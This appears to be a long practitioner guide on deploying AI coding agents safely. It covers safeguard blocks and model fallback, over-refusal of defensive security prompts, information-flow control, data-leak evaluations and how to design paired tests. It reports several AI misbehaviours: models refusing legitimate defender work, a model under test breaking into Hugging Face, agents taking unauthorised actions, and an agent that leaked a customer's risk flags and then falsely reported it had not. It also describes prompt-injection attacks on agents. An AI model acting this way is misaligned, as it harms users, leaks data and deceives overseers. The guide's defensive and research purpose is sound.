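At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate can be much higher for some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line coding tasks, Fable 5 was blocked and Opus 4.8 finished the trial 20.9% of the time.

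Fable scored 84.3% on that benchmark. Mythos 5, the same model with relevant safeguards lifted, scored 88%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The safeguards seem to have removed 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Mythos led Opus, although only a fifth of the trials switched to Opus. The loss would have been about 1.1 points if Mythos's lead were the same on every task and Opus did as well on switched trials as on those it handled from the start. The larger loss may be because the stronger model's lead is greatest on the tasks that cause blocks, or because a model does worse when it takes over halfway. It could also be due to chance, since each score rests on only about 445 trials.

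A block can come late in a run. On ExploitBench, where models write exploits for a browser engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. An agent doing ordinary work could have edited many files by then.

In *A PDF Picked My Model*, Kaplan (2026) describes trying to cause a model switch with harmless material. He gave Claude Code a one-page undergraduate biology handout and asked Fable to summarise it, but Opus answered. The same thing happened when the agent fetched the text from a web page. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider could cause such a switch on purpose.

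Kaplan's firm, Origin, sells software that monitors agents. His test is only a demonstration, because he reports no repeated runs and no comparison with a handout on another subject. His request also told the model not to expand into "wet-lab SOPs" (laboratory procedures), so the handout wasn't the only biology in the context. His result is still credible because it matches what Anthropic documents. Anthropic updated the biology classifier nine days after he published, so the same handout might get through today.

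Kaplan's everyday experience may be more useful to operators than the test. He works in security, and his coding agents begin by reading his research notes. He writes that he can barely use Fable, whatever the task. An operator could have the same trouble with an agent whose memory holds old incident reports.

### Refusals of defensive security work

Security teams are likely to be affected most, because defenders and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from legitimate defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused the most, at 19.5%, and Llama the fewest, at 6.6%.

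The refusal rate varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

The models also refused more often when prompts contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5%, compared with 11.2% for other prompts). Campbell and colleagues call the two sets semantically equivalent, but the prompts came from real work and not from matched pairs, so those containing "payload" may well have been riskier requests. In a further analysis, a statistical model that used the meaning of the whole prompt predicted refusals far better than one that used only the suspicious words and claims of authorisation, so deleting the word "exploit" may not prevent many refusals.

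Surprisingly, models refused more often when students said they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the defending team. The refusal rate was 21.8% with such a claim and 11.6% without one. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat these claims as a trick because attackers also make them. The rate reached 50% when a prompt contained both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because the published percentages imply that only about ten of the roughly 120 prompts with a suspicious word also claimed authorisation.

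The researchers also removed the claims and reran the tasks, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same, but the drop amounts to about 11 prompts. If the researchers reran only the prompts that the models had refused, some would probably have succeeded even with the original wording. Rerunning those prompts unchanged would have shown how many.

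All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict what a current model will do. The finding about authorisation is still worth testing, because many operators include a statement of authorisation in the system prompt. Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may fail and report the job as complete.

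### Why providers cast the net so wide

Anthropic gives two main reasons for making the check broad. First, the same request can help a defender or an attacker, and attackers have enough to gain that they will keep looking for a way around any narrow check. Second, Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly and accepted some false positives to do so. The broad check stopped Fable from making any progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. More than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing found no universal way past it, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

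Asking people what they intend doesn't solve the problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search cloud storage for passwords, download them and erase the logs. Three frontier models refused it when the introduction was openly malicious but complied when only the introduction changed. Linder and colleagues propose that providers judge the technical content instead, weighing how much of an attack the model would carry out and how much harm could follow against the benefit to defenders. That should prevent many refusals of routine defensive work. It won't help a professional tester who needs a working exploit, because the exploit is equally dangerous whoever asks for it.

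Defenders answer that refusals hinder them more than attackers. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products, cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, and lost time, though Talos doesn't say how much. Attackers can avoid this delay by choosing an unrestricted model from the start.

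The complaint is fair about incident response, but it is less convincing as a case for removing the safeguards, because an attacker who uses an open model doesn't get Fable's abilities. Talos thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and the safeguards offer less protection to the extent that this is true.

### Verified access

Both providers relax some safeguards after checking who the customer is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of partners at launch.

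OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, includes a Blue tier and a Red tier. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Red is for authorised attack testing and requires stronger checks. OpenAI says Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but has no effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A team with Blue access therefore has to choose between the newer models and fewer refusals.

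The tiers differ greatly for offensive work. OpenAI measures how often a model completes advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The Next Web reports rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% for the same model with Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red. A penetration tester would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue. Blue is meant for malware analysis and incident response, and these figures are weak evidence of how much it helps there.

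Even after approval, some blocks remain and Daybreak is off by default. On newer models, a program has to request it explicitly. OpenAI also forbids using Daybreak in products for outside customers, so a company that sells a security agent can't pass its access on to those customers.

### What the agent should do after a block

The operator needs to decide this before deployment, because the defaults differ between products and may not suit the job. The choice depends mostly on how much damage a somewhat worse answer could do and whether anyone would notice.

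An agent should stop rather than switch models when poor work would look the same as good work. The clearest cases are a security review that ends with "no problems found", code that goes live unread, and actions that nobody can undo. Stopping also makes sense when the operator has approved only one model for a task. In Anthropic's apps, a setting makes the conversation pause instead of switching, and on the API the operator can leave the fallback off. The agent should discard any half-finished reply, including any tool request in it. It also needs a way to restore the files it had already changed, or stopping partway through a task could leave the project broken.

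A labelled fallback suits routine work that someone will check anyway, such as a summary of a biology handout. It is also the better choice in an emergency, when a prompt answer matters more than a stronger one. The operator should test the fallback model on the same tasks beforehand and name it in the request, because Anthropic's recommended model can change. The program should also write the model's name into the agent's report, because someone who reads the report the next morning won't have seen a notice on the screen.

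Cisco Talos suggests that operators keep a model under their own control to handle refused requests. This could have saved Hugging Face some time, and it is reasonable for a security team with the staff to run one. The operator then has to supply the safeguards the provider would have supplied.

If blocks are rare and the work can wait, it is often best to queue blocked runs for a person to review. The reviewer may quickly see that the block came from a search result or an old note that the task never needed, remove that text and restart the run. This stops working when there are hundreds of blocks a day, because reviewers will start approving runs without checking them. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises holding ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and refusing them when no reviewer is available. Likewise, a blocked run should stay stopped until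 someone has reviewed it.

Verified access is worth applying for when a team works with the blocked subject every day. A malware laboratory that relies on the other three options will keep having to deal with refusals. The team should apply well before the first emergency, because approval isn't automatic or guaranteed, and in August 2026 OpenAI didn't allow appeals of failed verifications.

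## Mapping what the agent reads and limiting what it can reach

Agents don't need much of the material that causes trouble. Kaplan's coding agents read his security research notes before every task, and an agent fixing a login form seldom needs a customer's name in its system prompt. An operator who knows what the agent reads can remove some of it, test the effect of the rest, and limit the damage that a mistaken or manipulated agent can do.

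### Drawing up an input register

An input register is a table with one row for each source the agent can read. In each row, the operator notes who can write to the source, what sensitive material it may hold, which of the four effects could follow (worse work, a refusal or model switch, disclosure, or hostile instructions), and what harm a bad result would do.

The most reliable way to find the sources is to run the agent on about twenty ordinary tasks and record everything that enters its context. A list made from memory will miss a lot, because much of the context never appears on the user's screen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, so an operator who follows that advice already has most of the data.

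The second column lists who can write to the source, which is easy to confuse with who owns it. A company owns its server logs, but if the server records the usernames from failed logins, anyone who can reach the login page can add a line to the log by typing it into the username field.

Take an imaginary firm that sells prescribing software to hospitals. The software stores each patient's medicines and calculates doses. The firm's coding agent reads a support ticket, looks for the fault, changes the code, runs the tests and proposes the change to a developer. Its register might look like this:

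| Source | Who can write to it | Sensitive material it may hold | Possible effects | Harm from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and project file | Lead developers, and anyone whose change they accept | Client names, including a military hospital | Worse work; hostile instructions | High: touches every task |
| Source code and outside libraries | The firm's developers and strangers | Names in licence headers, forgotten access keys | Worse work; disclosure; hostile instructions | High: a wrong dose or an open login |
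| Support tickets | Hospital staff, and anyone who emails the support address | Patients' names, records and screenshots | Refusal or switch; disclosure; hostile instructions | High: patient data in a public place |
| Test database | The test team, sometimes by copying a hospital's data | Real patient records | Disclosure | High: a breach affecting thousands of patients |
| Server logs | The software, and anyone who types into its forms | Passwords, patient numbers | Disclosure; hostile instructions | High: a way into a hospital's live system |
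| Security scans and incident notes | The security team and outside testers | Exploits, malware samples | Refusal or switch | Medium: a late fix, or one by a weaker model |
| Web pages | Anyone | Exploits, planted instructions | Refusal or switch; hostile instructions | Medium, but high if the agent can install what it finds |
| The agent's memory | The agent | Anything from the rows above | All four | Medium: one client's data in another client's task |

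The ticket row includes refusals because everyday hospital vocabulary overlaps with what biology classifiers are built to detect. If an undergraduate handout could cause a model switch, a ticket about antiviral doses might too.

The harm depends on the task as well as the source. The same ticket system contains requests to move a button and reports of a tenfold overdose, so the firm should grade each row by the task with the greatest potential harm among those that normally use it.

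### From the register to tests and permissions

Restricting the agent's permissions does little to prevent worse work or refusals, because the agent usually needs the file that contains the name causing the problem. The firm has to test for those failures. Testing is a poor defence against disclosure and hostile instructions, since fifty clean runs don't rule out a leak in the next one. The firm should limit those risks by restricting access.

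Before testing anything, the firm should delete what it can. If the system prompt names the military hospital for no particular reason, removing the name costs nothing. What remains gives a fairly short list of contexts to test:

- the client's name in a licence header or a ticket, where the agent will meet it even after the firm has cleaned up the prompt
- tickets that mention viruses, opioids or overdoses
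- scan reports that include a working exploit
- notes in memory from another client's task

The firm should begin with tasks that involve dose calculations and logins, where a flaw would do the most harm. It has little reason to test mentions of Tibet or Falun Gong, the best-known triggers, unless a client has a connection with them.

As for permissions, the worst combination is an agent that reads text from outsiders, holds secrets and can send data out. An attacker who wants to steal data through the agent needs all three. The firm can't do without the tickets, so it has to cut back the secrets and the ways out:

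- The agent gets no access to hospitals' live systems or to copies of their data. Invented patients will do for most tests.
- It can reach a fixed list of documentation sites and one package registry. General web search stays off, because a search query can carry a patient's name out as easily as an email can.
- It can change files only in its own working copy. It can't merge its changes, edit the project file or alter the build configuration.
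- It can draft emails and public bug reports, but a person sends them.

The firm could go further and use two agents. One would read the ticket and write a bug report without identifying details, and the other would see only the report. The joint guidance likewise recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. But a dosing error may appear only for one combination of age, weight and kidney function, so a cautious first agent may remove facts that the second one needs.

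### What official guidance asks of operators

The fullest official advice is still *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners published in May 2026. It gives the most weight to least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because these actions were carried out through a trusted agent.

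To prevent this, the agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, that its credentials expire when the job is done, and that software check its permissions at every request, not just at startup. The hospital software firm could give its agent a key to one repository that expires when the task ends.

Taken literally, the advice to stick to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would rule out most of the register. The agencies also describe a gradual approach, in which an operator gives the agent more access and independence as evaluations support it and reduces both after failures. The firm might start with documentation and display bugs, add tickets without patient data if that goes well, and leave dose calculations until last, if it automates them at all.

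The agencies want the operator or designer, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Another scenario shows why log deletion needs approval too. An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs, and recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and actions.

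Newer advice is stricter about containment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC recommends that operators of higher-risk agents run them in sandboxes (closed-off environments) and block all network connections except those on an approved list. It also says operators should be able to stop an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model, and warns against relying only on the model's built-in safeguards.

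In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September requires US departments to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies tell readers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The hospital software firm therefore can't rely on leaving a folder out of the agent's instructions to keep it off limits, and has to make sure the agent's account can't open it.

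NIST is developing more detailed US controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed subjects, but as of 20 October 2026 the project page offered only an outline for predictive AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

In their joint guidance, the agencies don't ask operators to check for degradation by comparing an agent's results across different kinds of context. Under "Performance monitoring", they note that poor performance may be a sign of compromise, but their recommendations there are about agents evading safeguards and using too many resources. The closest recommendation is to "vary contextual conditions" during evaluation, such as whether other agents are present, but it appears in a section for developers and vendors.

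An operator could therefore follow the guidance closely and still miss the problem. Suppose one run in twenty mentions the military hospital, and the vulnerability rate in those runs rises from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's example. The overall rate would go up by about 0.4 percentage points, and nobody would notice. The October practices wouldn't require anyone to report it either, because they define an incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies or controls, and slightly worse code compromises neither.

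### How often agents leak data in ordinary work

Much of the research on leaks concerns attackers who trick an agent into handing over data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) examines leaks that occur without an attacker. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, both government testing bodies, jointly ran the evaluation and published it in 2026.

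Singapore and Korea designed twelve office tasks, six each, that left sensitive material in the agent's path. In one, the meeting notes mentioned that the company was considering suing the people it was about to meet. Singapore's tasks were onboarding new employees (two tasks), scheduling a meeting, and handling a late delivery, a refund and a technical problem. Korea's were reporting security flaws, moving build settings from a private repository to a public one, passing a customer's details to two partners, booking a flight, writing a progress report, and writing a public help page.

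Each institute built its own version of all twelve tasks and ran three models ten times on each, for 720 runs in total. Baek and colleagues don't name the models, but A and B are closed, meaning only their providers hold the weights, and C has downloadable weights. An LLM judge checked each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about whether the agent did the job and others about whether it handled the data properly. The table adds up both institutes' results, excluding the 17 runs that hit a limit before finishing.

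| Model | Did the whole job correctly | Made no data-handling error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C (open weights) | 52% | 45% | 22% |

Overall, only about 27% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. This standard is strict, since a single missed criterion fails a run, and the agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria in every group of runs. But the 27% figure is more useful to an operator, because one leaked password can be enough to cause a breach.

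The agents did worst on two tasks that resemble a coding agent's work. In the first, they had to write publicly visible reports of security flaws without revealing the internal addresses, credentials and exploit details they had access to. They met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only one run in ten was free of data-handling errors. In the second, they had to move the build settings. Models A and B did everything the task required, but at most one run in ten was fully safe.

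The agents were good at recognising obvious secrets such as passwords. They had more trouble when the sensitivity depended on the audience or when someone pressed them. In the delivery task, another model played a pushy customer and asked who the supplier was and what it charged. In Singapore's runs, models A and C handled the delivery correctly every time but also broke a data-handling rule in every run, while model B never broke one.

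Judging only the agent's final answer would have missed many of these errors. In one refund case, the agent reasoned that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on her account. It then sent her a message listing them, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues therefore had the judge read the whole run, including the text of each email the agent sent.

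Reading the whole run also helps a reviewer distinguish a careful agent from one that never got far enough to leak anything. If the agent sent no email, the judge marked the criteria about that email as not applicable, so they didn't count in the agent's favour. On the Korean tasks in Korea's setup, the judge marked 19% of the safety criteria for model C as not applicable.

The refund case also shows the limits of written rules. The US agencies sensibly recommend telling an agent the scope and restrictions of its task, but this agent repeated the rule to itself and then broke it. A tool that couldn't read the risk flags would have been safer. An address book would also have made the onboarding task safer, because agents guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up and got the domain wrong at least eight times. In a real company, that mistake could have sent a handover note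 to a stranger.

The percentages are less reliable than the examples. The two institutes got quite different results on the same tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's setup and 35% in Korea's. The same model acted as both user and judge, and people checked only a tenth of the runs. The institutes also deliberately left secrets where the agents could find them, so an ordinary workload may produce fewer leaks. They gave the agents broad, unfiltered access and didn't test narrower access, so we can't tell from the evaluation how many leaks tighter permissions would have prevented.

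### Letting software decide where data may go

When an agent needs a piece of data, the operator can't withhold it but can use information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and rules, not the model, determine where it may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two labels, one for whether the data comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it.

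At the hospital software firm, it could work like this:

1. A hospital pharmacist sends a ticket about a wrong dose and attaches the patient's record. The software labels the ticket as untrusted, because an outsider wrote it, and as readable only by the firm's support team.
2. The model reads the ticket. Everything it writes from then on carries the same labels, even if it paraphrases.
3. The model decides to ask the maintainer of an open-source dosing library for help. It drafts an email that includes the patient's initials, weight and medicines.
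4. Before the email tool runs, the software compares the recipient with the list of permitted readers. The maintainer isn't on it, so the software blocks the email and asks a person whether to send it.

If *P* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set of recipients, the email can go out automatically only when *R* ⊆ *P*. Text that draws on two sources may go only to people who may read both (*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂). The rule would also have blocked emails to the wrongly guessed addresses, since a made-up address isn't on any list of permitted readers.

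The check compares labels, not text, so a paraphrase can't get past it, but it would also block an email to the maintainer that said only "thank you". Once the model has read one confidential ticket, nearly everything it does for outsiders needs approval.

One remedy is to keep the ticket out of the main model's context. FIDES, an earlier system that Kolluri and colleagues build on, stores untrusted text in a named variable. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second, isolated model answer a question about its contents. The main model can also read the text itself, but then its own context becomes untrusted.

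Prudentia, the new system, tells the model about the labels and rules so that the model can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document before opening it. If a harmless email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

Earlier work found that information-flow control reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because the unprotected agent could do anything it liked, whereas in practice a person would have to approve its riskier actions. They therefore counted approvals as well. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five repetitions:

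| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and rules only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

If a person is going to approve risky actions anyway, information-flow control saves work. If the agent has to run unattended, about 41% of the tasks still don't get done, though the model would have failed some of them anyway. With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. Roughly halving the interruptions is probably worth completing slightly fewer tasks.

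The real number of interruptions would be higher, because the count includes approvals only from successful runs. Most failed runs contained repeated attempts at blocked actions, and a person would have to handle those requests too, at least until they gave up on the run.

Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, which plants hostile instructions on web pages. The unprotected agent strayed from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. The user's tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text. A coding agent can't fix a bug without reading the bug report, so the AgentDojo figures better indicate what the hospital software firm should expect.

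Prudentia's rules are meant to stop attackers, not careless agents. They let an agent send confidential data to anyone if it decided to do so in a trusted context. If the patient's record had come from the firm's own database instead of an outsider's ticket, the email to the maintainer could have gone out. To prevent the kind of leak Baek and colleagues found, the firm would have to check the recipients of every outgoing message, and the figures above don't account for these checks.

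Somebody also has to keep the labels accurate. If the test team copies real patient records into a database labelled as public, the software will let those records leave the system. Even accurate labels won't prevent degradation, because a model that writes worse code for a military hospital will still do so if it can read the hospital's name.

### Choosing the model and where it runs

If access controls can't prevent degradation, the operator can use a provider's API, host the weights itself, use a retrained version of a model, or ban certain models. Each can remove some context effects, but the evidence doesn't support relying on any one option to remove all of them.

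A provider's API gives access to the strongest models, but the provider's classifiers block some requests and switch models on others. Choosing a leading American provider doesn't guarantee consistent performance either. Claude Opus 4.8 passed far fewer tests when its prompt described it as a librarian. The operator also has to send its data to the provider, which a hospital's contract may forbid.

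Running downloaded weights solves that problem and removes the provider's outside checks, but it won't remove anything the model learned in training. CrowdStrike and Hirundo both ran their models themselves and still reported worse code for some customers and, in CrowdStrike's case, many refusals. Self-hosting is therefore a reasonable way to protect confidentiality and avoid the provider's blocks, but a poor remedy for degraded output. The firm would also have to replace any useful protections the provider had supplied.

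Retraining has the most direct evidence behind it, because the gaps between customers disappeared in Hirundo's altered model. But Hirundo sells the treatment, and the evidence comes from its own test of one small model. More training does not necessarily remove the effects, since the smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects than R1 did. An operator who buys a retrained model should run its own tests on the original and retrained versions, including ordinary tasks unrelated to the trigger.

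A ban removes the banned model's triggers if it also covers fallback models, subagents and any model inside a supplier's tool, but the replacement may have triggers of its own. Banning models by country is also a crude way to filter for code quality, because Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, did best overall in Booz Allen's test. An operator may have other reasons for such a ban, such as a government customer's requirement.

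How much an agent leaks seems to depend heavily on the model, but an operator couldn't guess which models are careful from whether they are closed or open. In the evaluation by Baek and colleagues, one of the two closed models was far more careful than the other, which did about as badly as the open model. Three unnamed models are too few to generalize about closed and open weights. The hospital software firm would do better to shortlist two or three models that its contracts allow and test each on the contexts from its own register.

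## Testing the agent before deployment

The hospital software firm now has two or three candidate models and a short list of contexts that might affect them. Public benchmark scores don't measure whether the name of a military hospital makes an agent worse at dose calculations. CrowdStrike ends its report on DeepSeek-R1 by advising readers to test any agent thoroughly in the environment where it will be used, because generic benchmarks are not enough. The most direct way to do this is a paired test, in which the firm runs the same task with and without one piece of context and compares the results. However, a careless paired test can easily produce a false positive or miss a real effect.

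### Setting up the comparison

The best example to follow for the controls is an experiment on political news rather than code. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six AI models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and recorded which sources they cited. In most runs, the agent's memory held a short note about the user, such as a favourite publisher or a distrust of the mainstream media. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and memory ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

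The two runs in each matched pair differed only in the memory. A stand-in for the search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, in the same order for both runs. The memory appeared just before the question, and each run began in a new session with a fresh workspace. One memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk," was a placebo.

The placebo had no detectable effect on average, so the presence of a memory doesn't explain the other results. Naming a favourite publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. The note about distrusting the media raised citations of articles containing misinformation by 6.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 24% of answers without the note and 54% with it, while the three OpenAI models never cited any. Because models can differ this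 much, an operator should test every model it might deploy, including the fallback.

Five questions are too few to represent a real workload, and a coding agent needs many more tasks. Otherwise the hospital software firm can copy the design closely:

1. Collect real tasks, such as past tickets whose correct fix the firm already knows, and save the repository as it was before each fix.
2. Insert one context at a time, in the place where the agent would really meet it. The military hospital's name goes in a licence header, not in the system prompt.
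3. Write a neutral version of the same length and form. Here it would be the same header with the name of an ordinary hospital.
4. Write a placebo version, with a header line that has no bearing on anything, and keep a version with no insertion at all.
5. Run each version of each task several times, always from the same starting files and in a new session, with all the versions shuffled together.
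6. Remove anything that reveals the version before grading.

The main comparison is between the sensitive context and the neutral version. The other two versions show how much adding any text changes the results. Booz Allen used this kind of neutral version in its refusal tests, which matched tasks about China with similar tasks about Russia.

Shuffling the order of test runs matters because a hosted model can change during the test. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) compared two ways of giving a coding model feedback. The study called hosted models by short aliases, and for 142 early runs one alias pointed to an older version of Claude Sonnet. Lamberti noticed because every response recorded the exact model name, and then repeated those runs. If all the control runs had come first, the switch could have looked like an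 effect of the feedback.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the firm wants to detect a rise in the vulnerability rate from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's example. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the standard formula for the number of runs in each arm (each version under comparison) is:

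*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The result is about 414 runs per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs required.

Testing several contexts requires even more runs. If the firm tests 20 harmless contexts at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each context has to meet a 0.25% level, and the firm needs about 790 runs per arm. With only four contexts it needs about 590, which is a good reason to keep the list short. Holm's correction, which Hagar used, applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result and slightly looser ones to the rest. It protects equally well against false alarms and never detects fewer real effects.

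A firm with 20 candidate contexts can save money by testing in two stages. It first runs each context 100 times and keeps the five with the worst results, whether or not those results are statistically significant. A context that raises the rate from 19% to 27.2% would be among the five nearly nine times in ten if the other 19 had no effect. The firm then tests those five on new runs, with about 620 per arm. If the contexts can share one neutral version, the total is about 5,700 runs instead of 16,500. The chance of missing the harmful context rises from 20% to about 30%, which seems acceptable given the savings.

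The published experiments are small by this standard. With 250 programs for each version of the system prompt, CrowdStrike had a 59% chance of detecting a difference of this size, even without correcting for its 120 comparisons. The experiment in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that most closely imitated CrowdStrike's had 100 programs per arm and only about a 28% chance.

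That 28% assumes a baseline of 19%, but R1's baseline in one of the replication's experiments was 85%. With 100 runs per arm, that experiment was more likely to miss the effect than to find it. If a trigger added the same 8.2 points to 85%, the chance of detection would be about 46%. If it instead multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's example, the rate would rise only to 90%, and the chance of detection would be about 19%.

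Different cutoffs may explain part of the gap between the two baselines. Kroiz and Singh counted any score of 3 or higher on the five-point scale as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike doesn't give its cutoff. An operator can run a small pilot first. If nearly every program fails, or nearly none does, the test needs different tasks or a different cutoff.

### More tasks or more repeats

The arithmetic so far assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. If the agent always handles a certain password form correctly, the twentieth run with that form adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that when a benchmark's questions come in related groups, the correct error bars can be three times as wide as the usual ones.

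Treating reviews of the same code changes as independent can change a study's conclusion. In the pilot for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models reviewed the same code changes. An analysis that treated all the reviews as independent gave a p-value of .044, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong 4.4% of the time. Accounting for the shared code changes raised the p-value to .19, which is not significant.

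Lamberti ran 36 tasks 13 times in each arm, which gave 468 pairs per model. Because repeats of the same task gave similar results, those pairs carried about as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the measure. Lamberti concluded that adding tasks would have made the test more sensitive, but adding repeats would not.

Pairing recovers some of the lost precision. Some tasks are much harder than others, and a comparison of two overall averages treats those differences as noise. If the firm subtracts one arm's result from the other's for each task, the difficulty of the task cancels out. With *N* tasks and *K* repeats per arm, the variance of the average difference is:

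(τ² + 2σ²/*K*) / *N*

Here τ is the standard deviation of the context's true effect across tasks, and σ² is the average variance between repeats of the same task. Extra repeats reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. The table shows four ways to divide 400 runs per arm between tasks and repeats to detect an 8.2-point difference, assuming τ is 15 points and σ² is 0.10.

| Tasks | Repeats of each | Chance of detecting the difference |
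|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 53% |
| 40 | 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 4 | 86% |
| 400 | 1 | 94% |

With 20 tasks, no number of repeats would bring the chance to 80%. Few firms have 400 suitable past tickets, and a few repeats also show how erratic the agent is on a single task, so about 100 tasks with four repeats each is a sensible target. Even that may not be enough. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, gives each model 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, yet for a typical pair of models it can reliably detect only differences of about 9.2 points or more. The difference between two models probably varies more from task to task than the difference between one model's results with two licence headers, but nobody can know τ before a pilot.

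The test should use the same temperature as the deployed agent, even if a lower one might seem to need fewer repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 repository tasks, ten times per configuration. Scores from identical configurations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst run, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature but 20.4% at zero.

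With one run per task in each arm, the firm can analyze the results with McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the tasks on which one run passed and the other failed, and checks whether the failures are split evenly between the two arms. When Santos de Moura and colleagues tested malicious project files, these pairs split 15 to 15, which is no evidence of an effect.

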